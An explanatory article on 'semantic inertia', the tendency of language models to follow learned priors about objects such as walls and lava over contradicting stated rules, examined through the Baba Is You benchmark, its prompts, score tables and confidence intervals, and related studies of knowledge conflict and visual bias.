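# Semantic inertia in language models: when what a model knows about walls and lava overrides the stated rules of a grid game

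## The game Baba Is You and how a language model is asked to play it

Semantic inertia is a language model's tendency to act on what it learned about an object in training even when a stated rule contradicts it. Most writing about walls and lava treats walls as barriers and lava as deadly, so a model may keep treating a wall as a barrier even when a task makes it the object the player steers. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, named this failure and measured it with Baba Is You, a puzzle game whose rules the player can rewrite during play. The game suits this purpose because its rules are short and exact, so anyone can work out which move they require and compare it with the model's move.

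### Objects, words and rules

The Finnish developer Arvi Teikari, who works under the name Hempuli, built a first version of Baba Is You at a game-making event in 2017 and released the full game in March 2019. A level is a grid seen from above. Some squares hold objects, such as Baba (a small white creature), walls, rocks, flags, skulls and lava. Others hold blocks with a single word on them. When three word blocks line up as a noun, the word IS and a property, they form a rule that applies to every object of that kind as long as the blocks stay in line. The blocks must run in that order from left to right or from top to bottom, so BABA IS YOU is a rule but YOU IS BABA is not, as Charity, Khalifa and Togelius explain in *Baba is Y'all* (2020).

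The player can also push the word blocks by walking into them, which moves each block one square. Pushing a word out of line ends its rule at once, and pushing another word into the gap creates a new rule. Ferland and Kher (2022), in *NP-Hardness of a 2D, a 2.5D, and a 3D Puzzle Game*, give a simple example in which walls and a skull separate Baba from the flag, and the rule SKULL IS DEFEAT makes the skull lethal. The player pushes the IS down one square, which ends the rule, and Baba walks over the skull to the flag. Level designers can protect a rule by placing its words where the player cannot move them, such as in a corner.

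The full game has dozens of properties, but eight are enough to follow the experiments. The definitions here match those in *Baba is LLM* (van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn, 2025), which uses KILL instead of DEFEAT.

- YOU: the arrow keys move every object of this kind, all at the same time.
- WIN: the player wins when a YOU object shares a square with this object.
- STOP: nothing can move into this object's square.
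- PUSH: an object that moves into this one shoves it one square onward, if there is room.
- DEFEAT: this object destroys any YOU object that touches it and leaves everything else alone.
- SINK: this object destroys both itself and whatever touches it.
- HOT: this object destroys any MELT object that touches it.
- MELT: this object vanishes when it touches something HOT, and otherwise nothing happens to it.

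No object has any of these by nature. According to Intel's *Baba Is You, a puzzle game about words and rules*, Teikari started with the image of an ice block that could survive lava if the player wrote ICE IS NOT MELT. In that early plan, objects had built-in traits that the player could cancel. Teikari later decided that the game was more interesting if objects had no traits until a rule supplied them. *Baba Is Universal* (Abel and Hendrickson, 2024) describes the finished game as one in which any noun can go with any adjective and kinds of objects do not fundamentally differ.

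A wall blocks Baba only while the rule WALL IS STOP is in force. If that rule is broken, or if no rule mentions walls, Baba can walk through them. LAVA IS HOT harms Baba only if BABA IS MELT also holds, but someone who has met lava in other games will tend to steer around it even when it is harmless.

Xu and colleagues use LAVA IS SAFE as an example of a rule that makes lava harmless, but the rule would mean something else in the commercial game. There, SAFE protects an object from destruction, according to Esolang's *Baba Is You*, a wiki entry that lists the game's properties, so the rule would protect the lava and do nothing for Baba. Lava in the original game is already harmless unless a rule makes it dangerous.

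### One board under two sets of rules

An example board has three rows and five columns. On it, `b` is Baba, `w` is a wall, `f` is a flag and a dot is an empty square. The words that form the rules are elsewhere, out of the player's reach.

```
. . . . .
. b w f .
. . . . .
```

Suppose first that the rules are BABA IS YOU, WALL IS STOP and FLAG IS WIN. The player steers Baba, and the flag is two squares to the right with a wall in between. Pressing RIGHT achieves nothing, because the wall stops Baba. The shortest solution goes around: UP, RIGHT, RIGHT, DOWN. (DOWN, RIGHT, RIGHT, UP is just as good.)

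If the rule WALL IS STOP is removed and the other two rules stay, the answer is RIGHT, RIGHT, which takes Baba through the wall's square to the flag.

In the second case, WALL IS YOU replaces BABA IS YOU and WALL IS STOP, while FLAG IS WIN remains. The objects are in the same places, but the player now controls the wall instead of Baba, and the wall is next to the flag. The correct answer is a single move, RIGHT. A player who overlooks the change and enters the four moves from the first case moves the wall up, right twice and down, so it ends one square past the flag and the level remains unsolved.

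The trick comes from the commercial game, where the third level makes the player a wall, according to Yekbot's *Baba is You Walkthrough (Tips and Reference)*.

On a board this small, the rules are the only difficulty, but in other levels a player can understand every rule and still fail to find a way to win. Ferland and Kher proved that deciding whether a player can win a given level is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

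### What the model receives

A prompt is the text given to a language model to respond to. Xu and colleagues gave the model a prompt with a one-line statement of the task (the game's name and an instruction to win the level) and four other parts, but no picture.

The first part is a legend that assigns a character to each thing on the board. Capital letters and symbols stand for word blocks: `B` for BABA, `=` for IS, `Y` for YOU and `#` for WALL (because `W` stands for WIN). Lowercase letters stand for the objects themselves, which the legend gives names such as ICON_WALL.

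Next comes a list of the active rules, written out in English words. The model does not have to find them on the map.

The map comes next, as rows of characters. The sample level in the paper has nine rows and eleven columns. A ring of walls surrounds Baba, with the flag in a gap on the right side and a rock between Baba and the flag, so the middle row is `. . w . b r f . . . .`. The four rules are the usual ones, BABA IS YOU, FLAG IS WIN, ROCK IS PUSH and WALL IS STOP, and their words are along the top and bottom edges. Moving RIGHT twice wins the level. The first move pushes the rock onto the flag's square, which is possible because the flag is neither STOP nor PUSH. The second pushes the rock out of the ring and moves Baba onto the flag.

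In the last part, the model is instructed to identify what it controls and what it must reach, plan a path, push word blocks if the rules need changing, and output only a sequence of moves from UP, DOWN, LEFT and RIGHT. The simulator that Xu and colleagues cite, *baba-is-auto* (Ohk, 2020), is an open-source copy of the game and has only these four actions.

The prompt lists the rules, so a model that ignores WALL IS YOU cannot have missed it merely by misreading the map. But a model can also fail by losing track of the board. Xu and colleagues gave the models no outside tools and no view of the board after each move, so a model has to write its whole answer while keeping track of every position itself, and one mistake near the start can ruin the rest of the sequence.

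Other studies present the game differently. Van Wetten and colleagues used three prompts, the simplest of which left out the active rules, so the model had to find them in the grid. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) has a version with no map. The prompt instead lists each object by its distance from the player ("wall 4 steps to the right"), and the model must reply with one short thought and one move at a time. Because these set-ups differ so much, their scores are not directly comparable.

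### How a model gets from the prompt to a move

Developers create a language model mainly through pretraining. They have it predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. The parameters come to reflect regularities in the text. For example, people in the text often run into walls, climb them or hide behind them, but rarely play as one. The model's prior about walls is the set of expectations it has from this training, before it is given the rules of a task.

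A prompt does not change the model's parameters. The rule WALL IS YOU is three words among a few hundred characters of other text, while the prior is stored in the parameters that process those words. Both can influence the answer.

The next-token probabilities show how much each of them does so. At every step, a model assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the software around it picks one, either at random according to those probabilities or by always taking the most probable. Suppose a model is asked for the first move on the small board, with WALL IS YOU in force, and gives 0.5 to UP, the first step of the detour around the wall, and 0.3 to RIGHT (invented figures). If the software always takes the most probable token, the answer is UP, and someone who sees only that answer can't tell how probable RIGHT was. Xu and colleagues therefore also ran a separate test in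 which they asked for a single move and read the probabilities of the candidate moves directly from the model.

A model can also write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain of thought. The model then uses these written steps, along with the prompt, to predict what comes next. If it has written "I control the wall, and the flag is directly to its right", it becomes much more likely to answer RIGHT. Sometimes a line in the prompt is enough to get a model to reason this way. Van Wetten and colleagues ended their prompts by asking the model to understand the problem first, then make a plan and carry it out. Many recent models have been trained to reason at length without being asked.

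Xu and colleagues tested models with and without written reasoning, and they call both setups "direct policy" because the model itself supplies the moves. The prompt for the reasoning version adds a line telling the model to think step by step, but keeps the earlier instruction to output only the moves. A model that strictly outputs only the moves can't write out its reasoning unless it does so separately before the answer.

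The transition function T takes a board and a move and returns the next board under the current rules. If S is the board, a is the move and R is the set of active rules, the next board is T(S, a; R). Chess doesn't need R because its rules never change, but Baba Is You does, because its active rules depend on where the word blocks are. A move that pushes a word can therefore change the function that applies to the next move. On the small board, with a = RIGHT, T returns the same board if R contains BABA IS YOU and WALL IS STOP. If R contains WALL IS YOU instead, T returns a board with the wall on the flag, which is a win.

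Since a transition function is a procedure, a model can write it as a computer program. Xu and colleagues have a second prompt that asks for exactly this. It supplies the outline of two Python functions for the model to fill in: `next_state`, which returns the new board after a move, and `check_win`, which tests whether a YOU object and a WIN object share a square. A completed program printed in the paper shows how this works. It keeps one list of characters for each of the eight properties above. For every object on the YOU list it finds the square ahead and goes through the cases in order:

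1. If something on the PUSH list is there, the program shoves it along, provided that nothing blocks the far end of the row.
2. If something on the STOP list is there, the moving object stays where it is.
3. If something on the DEFEAT list is there, the moving object disappears. With SINK both objects disappear, and a MELT object disappears on entering a HOT square.
4. In every other case the object moves.

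A wall blocks if its character is on the STOP list and moves if it is on the YOU list. The program has no line specifically about walls.

The coding prompt also has a flaw, because its legend reverses the one in the move prompt. It labels capital letters as objects and small letters as "icons/text blocks", although the map is the same. Read literally, the legend turns the ring of walls in the sample level into a ring of word blocks, and the `B` in the top left corner, which is part of the rule BABA IS YOU, into Baba. A model that followed this legend could write a program that moves the wrong things even if no prior about walls influenced it.

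## What counts as semantic inertia, and whether the prior is visual

Xu and colleagues describe semantic inertia in their abstract as an inability to inhibit learned priors when rules in the prompt contradict them. In their introduction it is a tendency for stored knowledge to override reasoning from the prompt, and in their review of earlier work it is a tendency to favour stored knowledge over any information in the prompt. This last definition is broad enough to cover a model that rejects a sentence in a news article. "Inability" is arguably too strict, and "tendency" fits the results better, because several models in the study solved some of the levels whose rules contradict priors and failed others.

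All three wordings concern the cause of a wrong move, and a wrong move on its own doesn't reveal its cause.

### Conditions for calling a failure semantic inertia

An experimenter can make the definition testable by requiring five things:

- The model has the prior. With no rules in the prompt, it treats walls as barriers.
- A stated rule contradicts the prior, so that the two lead to different moves.
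- The model can report the rule.
- The model's move is the one the prior suggests.
- The model solves the same level when the names and the rules agree.

Repeating a rule shouldn't count as reporting it, because a model can copy WALL IS YOU from the prompt without working out that the arrow keys now move the wall. A better check is to ask which object moves when the player presses RIGHT. If the model answers "Baba", then even before it had to choose a move, the prior had affected how it understood the rule.

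*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, checks both that a model has the prior and that it can report what contradicts it. The study uses pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks each model what colour the strawberry is in the picture and what colour strawberries usually are. The analysis keeps only the pictures for which the model answers both questions correctly.

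Testing whether the names cause an error requires a matched level where names and rules agree. On the small board from the previous section, the middle row is `. b w f .`, and under WALL IS YOU the answer is RIGHT. Swapping the two objects gives `. w b f .`, and under BABA IS YOU the answer is still RIGHT. If a model reliably gets the second board right but starts a detour on the first, the names are the likely reason.

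However, a model could solve the swapped board without reading any rules, because its prior is that the player controls Baba. Invented names avoid this problem. If the wall becomes a "dax", Baba becomes a "fep" and the rule is DAX IS YOU, the model has no prior to help or hinder it. Xu and colleagues did exchange some names, such as BABA and ROCK, but they did so to check their finding about model size. They report that the trend held but give no separate scores for the exchanged versions.

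Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, ran the neutral-name comparison with redefined words instead of game levels. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and then asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", but the ordinary meaning of "doctor" favours "hospital". The control prompt changes only "doctor", replacing it with a word that has weak associations, such as "class". Wang scored each prompt by subtracting the log probability of "hospital" from that of "forest". Compared with the control, the familiar word lowered this score on average in all 11 model settings, by 1.31 to 2.71 (in natural logarithms). Of the four wordings of the definition, the one beginning "In this game" had the largest average effect, 3.15.

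A model can score lower and still prefer the right answer. In the doctor example, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct averaged 16.64 with neutral words and 8.03 with "doctor", but a score of 8.03 still means that "forest" is about 3,000 times as probable as "hospital". The prior reduced the model's preference for the right answer but didn't reverse it, so this isn't semantic inertia in the sense of acting on the prior. Xu and colleagues use the same criterion in their probability test, where they count a case only if the move that fits the prior is more probable than the move that fits the rule.

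### Sorting wrong answers by cause

The clearest case of semantic inertia is a model that reads WALL IS YOU and still routes around walls. Xu and colleagues describe something close to this in o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. It occasionally identified WALL IS YOU in its reasoning but then produced what they call "a STOP action". STOP isn't one of the four moves the prompt allows, so they presumably mean a move that treats the wall as a barrier. They don't report how many times this happened. They also show a Gemini model handling a similar conflict correctly. With ROCK IS YOU in force, its output stated that the player now controlled the rocks and had to move one onto the flag.

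Even the clear case has another possible explanation. The prompt opens by naming the game, "Baba Is You", which is also, word for word, the rule that WALL IS YOU has replaced. A model that tries to steer Baba might be following this line rather than anything it learned in training. Leaving the title out of the prompt would rule out this explanation.

A model that misreads the map can produce the same move as one that follows its prior. Suppose a model correctly treats the wall as the object it controls, but misreads the flag as being directly above the wall. It answers UP, which is also the first step of Baba's detour. This model would make the same mistake if the objects had invented names, so the mistake isn't semantic inertia.

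The same comparison accounts for a model that interprets the rules correctly but can't find a path. On a large level, it may correctly identify the walls as what it controls but lose track of them after six moves. Such failures are probably common. When Xu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for moves directly, it solved under 9% of the levels whose rules agree with priors, so semantic inertia isn't needed to explain most of its failures on other levels.

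Semantic inertia is harder to identify when the game cancels a rule partway through. Suppose WALL IS STOP holds at the start, the model pushes STOP out of line, and it keeps avoiding walls afterwards. It may be following its prior about walls or still applying the cancelled rule. Repeating the test with KEY IS STOP would separate the two explanations, because hardly anyone expects a key to block the way. A model that still avoids keys after the rule is cancelled is relying on the old rule.

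This kind of error is easy to make in Xu and colleagues' setup. The model writes all its moves at once, so the prompt's list of active rules is out of date as soon as a move deactivates one of them. Failures on levels where the player has to change the rules are therefore weak evidence about priors.

Finally, a model may avoid walls when no rule mentions them. Such walls block nothing in the game, but the prompt doesn't include this default. A model unfamiliar with the default has to guess, and it's reasonable to guess that walls block movement. This isn't semantic inertia, because no stated rule contradicts the prior. It would be if the prompt added that objects without rules have no effect.

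One of Xu and colleagues' examples is WALL IS PASS. The finished program printed in their paper has no list for PASS, so in that program a wall with this rule behaves like a wall with no rule. A model that avoids the wall makes the same mistake on the board in both cases, but it contradicts a stated rule only when the prompt includes WALL IS PASS.

### Related failures with other names

Researchers who study question answering use the term "knowledge conflict" when a passage in the prompt disagrees with what a model learned in training. Semantic inertia is a kind of knowledge conflict, but it involves a rule instead of a passage. If a passage gives the wrong capital of France, the model should still answer Paris. The rule WALL IS YOU can't be mistaken, because it determines what is true in the game. Wang likewise argues that blending new information with old beliefs is sensible when the information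 is uncertain, but that a definition is certain within its scope. We therefore can't infer how often a model should, or will, follow game rules from how often it trusts passages.

"Logic inertia" is a different failure from semantic inertia. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, use the term for models that continue a deduction even though the premises contradict each other. They added a contradictory fact to small sets of facts and rules, and expected the model to stop and answer "false" to every question. GPT-4o did so for 56.0% of questions. In a typical failure, the premises were "A implies B", "A" and "not B", and GPT-4o often noticed the contradiction but still concluded B.

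This resembles o1-preview naming a rule and ignoring it, but both sides of the conflict that Bao and colleagues study are in the prompt, and nobody has expectations about the letter B that could override a premise. Their scoring also depends on a convention, because in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement, including B. "False" is the right answer only under the more cautious rule they adopted.

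Xu and colleagues also compare semantic inertia to two effects from human psychology, one of which is functional fixedness. *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) defines functional fixedness as a bias that limits people's ability to use objects beyond their traditional functions. *MacGyver* (2023) tests language models for this bias with 1,683 written problems, one of which requires using a wine bottle as a rolling pin.

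In that problem, the solver isn't told that the bottle can roll dough, and the whole difficulty is thinking of it. With WALL IS YOU, the prompt states the wall's new function and the model only has to act on it. The analogy works better for levels in which the player must think of making a wall passable and then push the words into place. But Xu and colleagues apply the term to models that fail when a rule such as WALL IS PASS is already in force, where the comparison is loose.

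The second comparison is with the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the colour of ink when it spells the name of a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. The experimental design carries over well. The tester keeps the required answer the same and changes only whether something familiar competes with it, as Wang does with "doctor" and "class". Wang calls the analogy "methodological" and does not claim that models have anything like the human perceptual process.

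In the classic Stroop task, people are mainly slowed down and usually still name the right colour. A language model can't take longer over a one-word answer, because it does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. It can write more reasoning first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, averaging 1,240 tokens on levels that agree with priors and 3,310 on levels that contradict them. The extra reasoning could be a form of hesitation, but it could also mean that the contradicting levels are harder. A wrong move also doesn't show that a model tried and failed to suppress a response, which is what psychologists mean by a failure of inhibition.

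The competing answer in a Stroop test is also printed on the card, whereas in the game it comes from the model's prior, because nothing in the prompt states that walls block. Tests that give models Stroop cards therefore measure competition between two things the models are shown. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) did this with 100 images and found that most of the six models became much less accurate when the word and the ink colour didn't match. The question was "What color is the word in this image?", which can also mean the colour that the word names, so some answers marked wrong may be correct under that reading.

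### Whether the prior comes from words or pictures

Xu and colleagues' prompts contained only characters and names such as ICON_WALL, with no sprites (the game's small pictures), so any expectations the models had about walls had to come from these names. Yet Xu and colleagues often describe the prior as visual. They write that perceiving a wall sprite triggers the idea of an obstacle, and they attribute failures to the "visual prior" of a wall.

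One partial exception is the layout of the sample level, which is the closest thing to a visual cue in the prompt. The wall letters form a ring around Baba with a single gap, which the flag fills. A nearly complete ring of identical characters suggests an enclosure whatever the legend calls them, so a model might respond to the shape as well as to the name. The experiments don't separate the two effects. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works on grids of symbols and might need an added perception module to work with images.

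In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the conflict is in a picture. They altered images of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been correct for the ordinary object. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%.

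The perfect score on ordinary images is weak evidence that the models can see the number of legs, because a model can answer "four legs" from memory without counting. But Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image-processing component, and it got the leg count right 95.26% of the time. This suggests that information about the extra legs was available to the models, even though their final answers didn't reflect it.

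But the overall average mixes different kinds of conflict. One of the seven image types, invented by Vo and colleagues, is a grid of dots or tally marks in which one cell breaks the pattern. No model could have learned about these grids in training. The misleading pattern is in the image itself, as it is on a Stroop card. Accuracy on these grids was still only 22.44%.

Both the picture and the subject's name seem to affect accuracy. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%. Accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points when they printed the subject's name on the altered image.

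A larger follow-up, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to the picture. It built 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images and tested 16 models on them, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the altered images weren't hard to read. Of the models' wrong answers, 77% were the usual number for that object, whereas poor counting alone should have spread them over many numbers.

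Alzahrani and colleagues then replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot". Accuracy barely changed, so they conclude that the bias must come from the vision side. Their test shows that the picture is enough to trigger the expectation, but not where the model learned it. A model could recognise a parrot by sight and then use a fact about parrots that it learned from text.

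They also warned the models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw. This raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points, to 53.8%, so most of the errors remained. The warning is the closest the experiment comes to a stated rule, but it is much less specific than WALL IS YOU, which identifies the object and what has changed about it.

In *VTK-Bench*, Lu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested which answer models chose when a picture, a written statement and a prior each supported a different one. They first confirmed that each model could answer when all three agreed, and that it gave the expected answer without a picture. When the sources conflicted, the 11 models chose the prior's answer between 18.2% and 52.1% of the time, and every one chose it more often than the written statement's answer. However, the prior's answer was always option A, including in the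 two preliminary checks, so a model that habitually chose A would pass the checks and then appear to follow its prior.

A good model should have ignored the written statement in this test because it was false, whereas in Baba Is You the written rule is the one thing the model should trust. So none of these picture studies measures semantic inertia directly. They show that recognising a familiar object in an image can bring up a prior strong enough to override what the image shows. They don't test whether a model shown real sprites would do worse at Baba Is You than one given names.

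There is good evidence that people get priors from how objects look. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a simple platform game in which the player collects a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They changed how things looked without changing how the game worked, and a different group of 120 people played each version.

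| How objects looked | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Plain coloured blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Reversed meanings | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All object cues hidden | about 20 minutes | 40 |

In the reversed version, the enemy and spikes looked like coins and ice cream, the ladder looked like fire, and the key and door looked like spikes and enemies. Players took 2.5 minutes longer with plain blocks than with helpful pictures, and a further 1.8 minutes longer with the misleading pictures. The plain blocks, like neutral names in a test of language models, show how much of the slowdown came from losing useful hints and how much from being misled.

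Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller version of the game to a learning program with no prior knowledge, to check that the altered versions weren't just harder to see. The program needed about as many steps with plain blocks or decoys as with normal pictures. They didn't run it on the reversed version.

Dubey and colleagues told players only to finish as quickly as possible with the arrow keys, so the players had to die to learn that the ice cream was deadly. The experiment shows that people have these priors and that wrong ones slow them down. It doesn't show that people would keep jumping on the ice cream after a warning. People who know the rules may adapt well. In Xu and colleagues' study, after watching a tutorial video, human players solved 82.22% of the levels whose rules contradict priors.

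## The three-tier benchmark and its scores

Humans scored 82.22% on BabaBench, the set of Baba Is You levels that Xu and colleagues built to measure semantic inertia. It includes levels with ordinary rules as well as levels with strange ones, to show how well the same model plays when its priors are correct.

Xu and colleagues write each problem as a tuple (an ordered list), M_t = ⟨S_t, R_t, V⟩. S and R are the board and the active rules, as in the transition function, and t counts the moves so far. They don't define V, but it is presumably the vocabulary, the nouns and properties that can appear on word blocks. V has no subscript because it stays the same throughout a level.

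### The three tiers

In Tier 1, the rules agree with priors. Xu and colleagues give WALL IS STOP and KEY IS OPEN as examples. The sample level described earlier, which the player wins by moving RIGHT twice, belongs to this tier.

In Tier 2 the rules contradict priors, as LAVA IS SAFE and WALL IS YOU do. A simple level of this type (invented here, with `l` for lava) could look like this:

```
. . l . .
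b . l . f
. . l . .
```

The rules are BABA IS YOU, FLAG IS WIN and LAVA IS SAFE, which Xu and colleagues use to mean that lava does no harm. The solution is to move RIGHT four times, straight through the lava. A player who refuses to touch lava can't win, because the lava fills a whole column.

If the bottom lava square were empty, the same cautious player could go around and win in six moves. That would count as a solved level in the success rate, even though the player never acted on the rule. Xu and colleagues checked that the rules and the priors clearly conflict in each of their basic scenarios, but they don't say whether following the priors always fails. If it sometimes succeeds, Tier 2 scores understate how often models follow their priors.

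In Tier 3 the player has to change the rules during play. These levels typically start in a position where the player can't make progress under the initial rules. Here is another invented example, with `#`, `=` and `S` standing for the word blocks WALL, IS and STOP:

```
. . . . w . .
# = S . w . .
. . b . w f .
```

BABA IS YOU and FLAG IS WIN are also active, and Baba can't reach their words. The walls cut Baba off from the flag, but Baba is directly below the word STOP. Moving UP pushes STOP out of line and ends the rule. RIGHT, RIGHT, RIGHT, DOWN then takes Baba through the wall to the flag.

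Xu and colleagues describe a more elaborate version in which the player forms WALL IS PASS to escape and later breaks it up to block a pursuer. It's unclear how the pursuit works, because nothing moves by itself in the finished program they print.

### Where the levels came from

The paper has two accounts of how Xu and colleagues made the levels. In the first, they wrote 45 basic scenarios by hand, each with a conflict between rules and priors, and then, for the learning experiments, used a program to vary the positions and rule combinations. Two paragraphs later, they say they generated the levels of all three tiers with a program.

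For the tests in the main table, they report sampling 45 pairs of levels, each with one Tier 1 level and one Tier 2 level, and another 50 levels for Tier 3. These descriptions are easiest to reconcile if the 45 handmade scenarios are the Tier 2 levels and each has a Tier 1 partner with ordinary rules. But the word "sample" suggests that they drew the levels from a larger pool, and neither reading explains where the Tier 3 levels came from.

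They also don't say what the two levels in a test pair have in common. In the training pairs, the two levels share a map and differ only in their rules. If the test pairs work the same way, a drop from Tier 1 to Tier 2 is easier to interpret than if the maps differ too. They refer to an appendix for details of the construction, but it covers only the scenarios for the probability test and doesn't give board sizes or solution lengths.

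### The success rates

The table has two scores for each model on each tier, one as a direct policy and one for what Xu and colleagues call code-as-policy, where the model writes a program without extra training. They say this program solves the level directly. But in the coding prompt they print, they tell the model to write a simulator of the game, which can't win a level unless something else searches for the moves. If a search program found the moves, the code scores depend on that program as well as on the model's understanding of the rules.

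All figures are percentages of levels solved. The direct scores are for prompts without the added instruction to think step by step.

| Player | Direct, Tier 1 | Direct, Tier 2 | Direct, Tier 3 | Code, Tier 1 | Code, Tier 2 | Code, Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.89 | 2.22 | 0.00 | 13.33 | 11.11 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.33 | 6.67 | 2.22 | 62.22 | 53.33 | 42.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 15.56 | 6.67 | 8.00 | 53.33 | 26.67 | 18.00 |
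| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.89 | 2.22 | 2.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 8.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.78 | 13.33 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 31.11 | 36.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.78 | 13.33 | 8.00 | 68.89 | 31.11 | 30.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.22 | 13.33 | 10.00 | 71.11 | 31.11 | 28.00 |
| o1-preview | 57.8 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 62.2 | 26.7 | 30.0 |
| People | 95.56 | 82.22 | 78.00 | – | – | – |

These models came out between spring 2024 and the end of 2025, and newer ones had replaced all of them by late 2026. Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* covers some of the newer models on levels from the commercial game. Xu and colleagues' table also includes two methods that are more elaborate and use code. The best Tier 2 score was 53.33% for TheoryCoder and 75.56% for LCV, their own method.

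The two decimal places make the scores look more precise than they are. Tiers 1 and 2 have 45 levels each, so each solved level adds 2.22 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 26 levels in Tier 1 and 6 in Tier 2, Gemini 3 Pro solved 28 and 6, and o1-preview solved 26 and 5. In Tier 3, each solved level adds 2 points.

Two of the scores don't fit this arithmetic. As a direct policy, Qwen2.5-72B scored 2.22% on Tier 3, or 6.67% with the step-by-step line. These percentages match 1 and 3 levels out of 45, but no whole number of levels out of 50. Xu and colleagues may have run these two tests on 45 levels or divided by the wrong total. The code scores do fit 50 levels. By writing code, Qwen2.5-72B solved 28, 24 and 21 levels across the tiers. That total, 73 of 140 or 52.14%, matches the overall score that Xu and colleagues report for it in a separate test of generalisation.

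Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each solved 6 Tier 2 levels as direct policies and 14 by writing code. The matching scores could be a coincidence, or the same few levels could have been easy for all three. The paper gives only totals, not results for individual levels, so we can't tell which.

Tier 3 wasn't always harder than Tier 2, although Xu and colleagues present the tiers as increasingly difficult for a model with strong priors. DeepSeek's programs solved 36% of Tier 3 and 31.11% of Tier 2, and o1-preview scored slightly higher on Tier 3 with both methods. People found Tier 3 only a little harder than Tier 2.

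For four of the models, Xu and colleagues also report direct scores with the step-by-step line. The line helped Qwen2.5-72B most, raising its score from 6 levels to 13 in Tier 1 and from 3 to 9 in Tier 2. Qwen2.5-7B gained two levels in each of those tiers. Llama-3-70B gained one level in Tier 1 and none in Tier 2, and GPT-OSS-120B gained none in either.

### How much 45 levels can show

A different set of 45 levels would have given somewhat different scores. A 95% confidence interval describes this uncertainty. If researchers repeated a test many times with new levels and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

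The usual formula for such intervals works badly on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of different sizes and found that even with 100 questions, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when a model gets everything wrong. Qwen2.5-7B solved none of the 50 Tier 3 levels as a direct policy, so the formula would put its true success rate at exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

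One of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend is the Wilson interval. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of levels and z is 1.96, its two ends are:

```
(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

The Wilson interval is 0 to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B's 0 out of 50 and 43 to 71% for Claude's 26 out of 45. The next table lists the intervals for the most informative rows, along with each player's retention, which is the Tier 2 success rate divided by the Tier 1 success rate.

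| Player | Tier 1 levels solved | 95% interval | Tier 2 levels solved | 95% interval | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 26 | 43–71% | 6 | 6–26% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, direct | 28 | 48–75% | 6 | 6–26% | 0.21 |
| o1-preview, direct | 26 | 43–71% | 5 | 5–23% | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, direct | 8 | 9–31% | 6 | 6–26% | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, code | 31 | 54–80% | 14 | 20–46% | 0.45 |
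| Qwen2.5-72B, code | 28 | 48–75% | 24 | 39–67% | 0.86 |
| People | 43 | 85–99% | 37 | 69–91% | 0.86 |

For Claude, Gemini and o1-preview as direct policies, the Tier 1 and Tier 2 intervals are far apart. Claude's success rate fell by 44 points from Tier 1 to Tier 2 (95% interval: about 25 to 59 points).

The human drop is much less certain. People solved six fewer levels in Tier 2, a fall of 13 points, with an interval from about zero to 27 points. They may have found the contradictory rules a little harder, or there may have been no real difference.

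These calculations treat every level as an independent test. If a program made several of the levels by varying one scenario, a model that fails one of them will probably fail the others, so the 45 levels carry less information than 45 independent ones would. Bowyer and colleagues show that formulas that ignore such grouping also produce intervals that are too narrow. Xu and colleagues don't say which levels share a scenario, so nobody can correct for this from the published figures. The drops for the three strong models are so large that they would probably survive a moderate correction.

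### What retention adds

Retention, the share of Tier 1 performance a player keeps on Tier 2, makes it possible to compare players of different ability. When the rules contradicted priors, people kept 86% and Claude kept 23%. People beat Claude on both tiers, so Claude's low Tier 2 score alone could reflect weaker play in general. Weaker play doesn't explain the difference in retention, though, unless the Tier 2 levels are also harder in some other way.

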